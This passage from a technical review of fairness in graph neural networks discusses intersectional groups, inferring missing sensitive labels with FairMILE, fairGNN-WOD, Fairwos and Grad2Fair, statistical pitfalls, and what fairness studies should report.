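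Comparing every combination of attributes soon leaves few people in each group, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, as Buyl and De Bie point out. Five yes-or-no attributes give 32 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 people would have about 31 in each on average. Even the 40-point difference in the table is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because it compares two groups of only ten.

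Few methods designed for graphs handle several attributes at once. *FairMILE* (He, Gurukar and Parthasarathy, 2022) lists six earlier methods, including FairGNN, NIFTY, EDITS and Fairwalk, and only Bose and Hamilton's can do so. FairMILE shrinks a network by merging linked nodes, preferably ones with different attributes. It then embeds the smaller network and uses the result to compute vectors for the original nodes.

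However, FairMILE records each attribute separately when it merges nodes. Merging an African woman with an Asian man gives the same record as merging an African man with an Asian woman: one woman, one man, one African and one Asian. Balancing these records can mix each attribute well without balancing combinations of attributes, such as African women.

He et al. measure the gap between several groups as the standard deviation of their rates. With two groups, this is half the usual measure, the difference between the two rates, so a 5-point result in their paper corresponds to 10 points in most others. The standard deviation also gives little indication of how many groups are behind. It is 12.3 points for rates of 60%, 58%, 57% and 30%, where one group is behind, and 13.0 points for rates of 60%, 30%, 30% and 30%, where three are.

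Using more detailed groups also requires more confidence in the categories. Buyl and De Bie note that ethnicity labels are subjective and that people may report them differently at different times and places. The label "disability" covers very different circumstances. Dividing people more finely can reveal neglected groups, but it can mean treating uncertain labels as precise.

### Groups inferred from incomplete data

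Group labels are often unavailable. People may decline to give their ethnicity or gender for fear of discrimination, and the law may forbid asking. *fairGNN-WOD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US lenders that must treat groups fairly without collecting applicants' race, religion or sex.

An audit can use inferred groups instead, but mistakes in the inference tend to shrink the measured gap. Suppose the job site reaches 60% of the 100 majority members and 30% of the 20 minority members, and a program labels 80% of each group correctly. It labels 36 people as minority, of whom only 16 are. If its mistakes are unrelated to who sees the job, the measured rates are 59% for the inferred majority and 47% for the inferred minority, a gap of 12 points instead of the true 30.

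Wang and colleagues recognise another risk of training on inferred groups. A model that can change who is in each group can remove the gap without changing any decision. The site in this example shows the job to 66 of 120 people, or 55%. If the model labels as minority any 20 people of whom 11 see the job, then 55 of the other 100 see it, and both groups have a rate of 55%.

The fairGNN-WOD method tries to prevent this by inferring the groups before it trains the classifier and then keeping them fixed. The first stage looks for a hidden variable that helps explain people's features and links. A penalty discourages this variable from depending on the label, so that the model does not, for instance, infer race from loan decisions. The second stage divides each person's vector into parts, identifies the parts that reveal the inferred group, and masks the group information in them while trying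 to keep what is useful for the task.

In tests on Credit and the two Pokec networks, the researchers removed the group labels from the training and validation data but measured the gaps with the real labels.

| Network | Statistical parity gap, plain graph convolutional network | Statistical parity gap, fairGNN-WOD | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 11.7 | 3.6 | Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 75.4% |
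| Pokec-z | 7.5 | 2.8 | AUC rose from 0.699 to 0.703 |
| Pokec-n | 8.4 | 2.8 | AUC rose from 0.689 to 0.691 |

These reductions are large, but they do not show that the method inferred the right groups. Nothing in the training data specifies that the hidden variable should be age rather than, say, income. Wang and colleagues say that the inferred groups correlate highly with the real ones but give no figure. They also needed real labels for the test data to know that the gaps had narrowed.

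A newer method, *Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), does not use inferred groups. It uses gradients, which measure how strongly the error on a person's prediction responds to small changes in that person's features. The researchers found that misclassified people from different groups often had different gradients. Their method gives misclassified people with larger gradients more weight in a second round of training. On two of the four real networks they tested, it first trains a model mainly on confident predictions to make the existing bias easier to detect.

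They compared it with Fairwos, which does infer groups, using two kinds of GNN. The table gives statistical parity gaps averaged over five runs.

| Network and GNN | Plain GNN | Fairwos | Grad2Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, graph convolutional network | 11.9 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
| Credit, graph isomorphism network | 11.3 | 11.0 | 4.9 |
| Pokec-n, graph convolutional network | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Pokec-z, graph isomorphism network | 3.6 | 6.5 | 1.6 |

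Fairwos widened the gap in the last row, which supports the concern that inferring groups wrongly can do harm. However, that result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. In the other rows, Fairwos reduced the gap slightly.

Grad2Fair's results also relied on group labels in one respect. Zhu and colleagues left out the first round of training on Credit and Pokec-n after comparing results with and without it. Without group labels, they could have compared accuracy but not fairness, and might not have known to leave out that round.

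Zhu and colleagues also propose GradDist, a measure of bias that needs no labels. It is the distance between the two highest peaks in the distribution of the misclassified people's gradients, divided by the full range. On three sets of seven synthetic networks, its correlation with the amount of bias the researchers had built in was between 0.87 and 0.90.

That is encouraging, but the synthetic networks had only one sensitive attribute, and the researchers controlled how strongly it affected the data. In a real network, two peaks could separate young people from old people, or people with many links from people with few. On Pokec-z, the gradients of the two regions overlapped completely before the extra training round, so the peaks could not have measured bias by region. GradDist might help decide where to look for a problem, but a low value is not evidence that the model treats a particular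 minority fairly.

### What a study should report

To let readers try other groupings, a study needs to publish counts for each group in each community, including how many people have each label and each prediction. It should also give the direction of every gap and a confidence interval. For the example of Simpson's paradox, such a report would look like this:

| Comparison | Majority | Minority | Minority minus majority | 95% interval |
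|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community A | 80 of 100 | 9 of 10 | +10 | −10 to +30 |
| Community B | 2 of 10 | 30 of 100 | +10 | −16 to +36 |
| Both combined | 82 of 110 | 39 of 110 | −39 | −51 to −27 |
| Both, with each group spread evenly | 50% | 60% | +10 | −7 to +27 |

The intervals show that the minority's overall deficit is far larger than chance would produce, but its lead within communities could easily be chance, so these data do not establish that the site favours minority members within communities. The data do show that most of the deficit comes from the difference between communities A and B, so an investigation should start there.

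Researchers should also report where the groups came from. For a sensitive attribute, this includes whether people reported it themselves or a program inferred it, and how often the program was wrong. For detected communities, it includes the algorithm, its settings and whether every model used the same communities. Researchers should choose the main grouping before they see the gaps, since otherwise they can pick the one that makes their method look best. They should then repeat the analysis with at least one other reasonable grouping and publish the result even if it disagrees with the first.

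Some groups will be too small for a useful measurement. If two groups both have true positive rates of about 70%, estimating the gap between them to within five percentage points takes roughly 650 people with a positive label in each group. A community of 16 people is too small for that precision, so researchers should report that they could not measure its gap reliably rather than treat a small observed gap as evidence of fair treatment.
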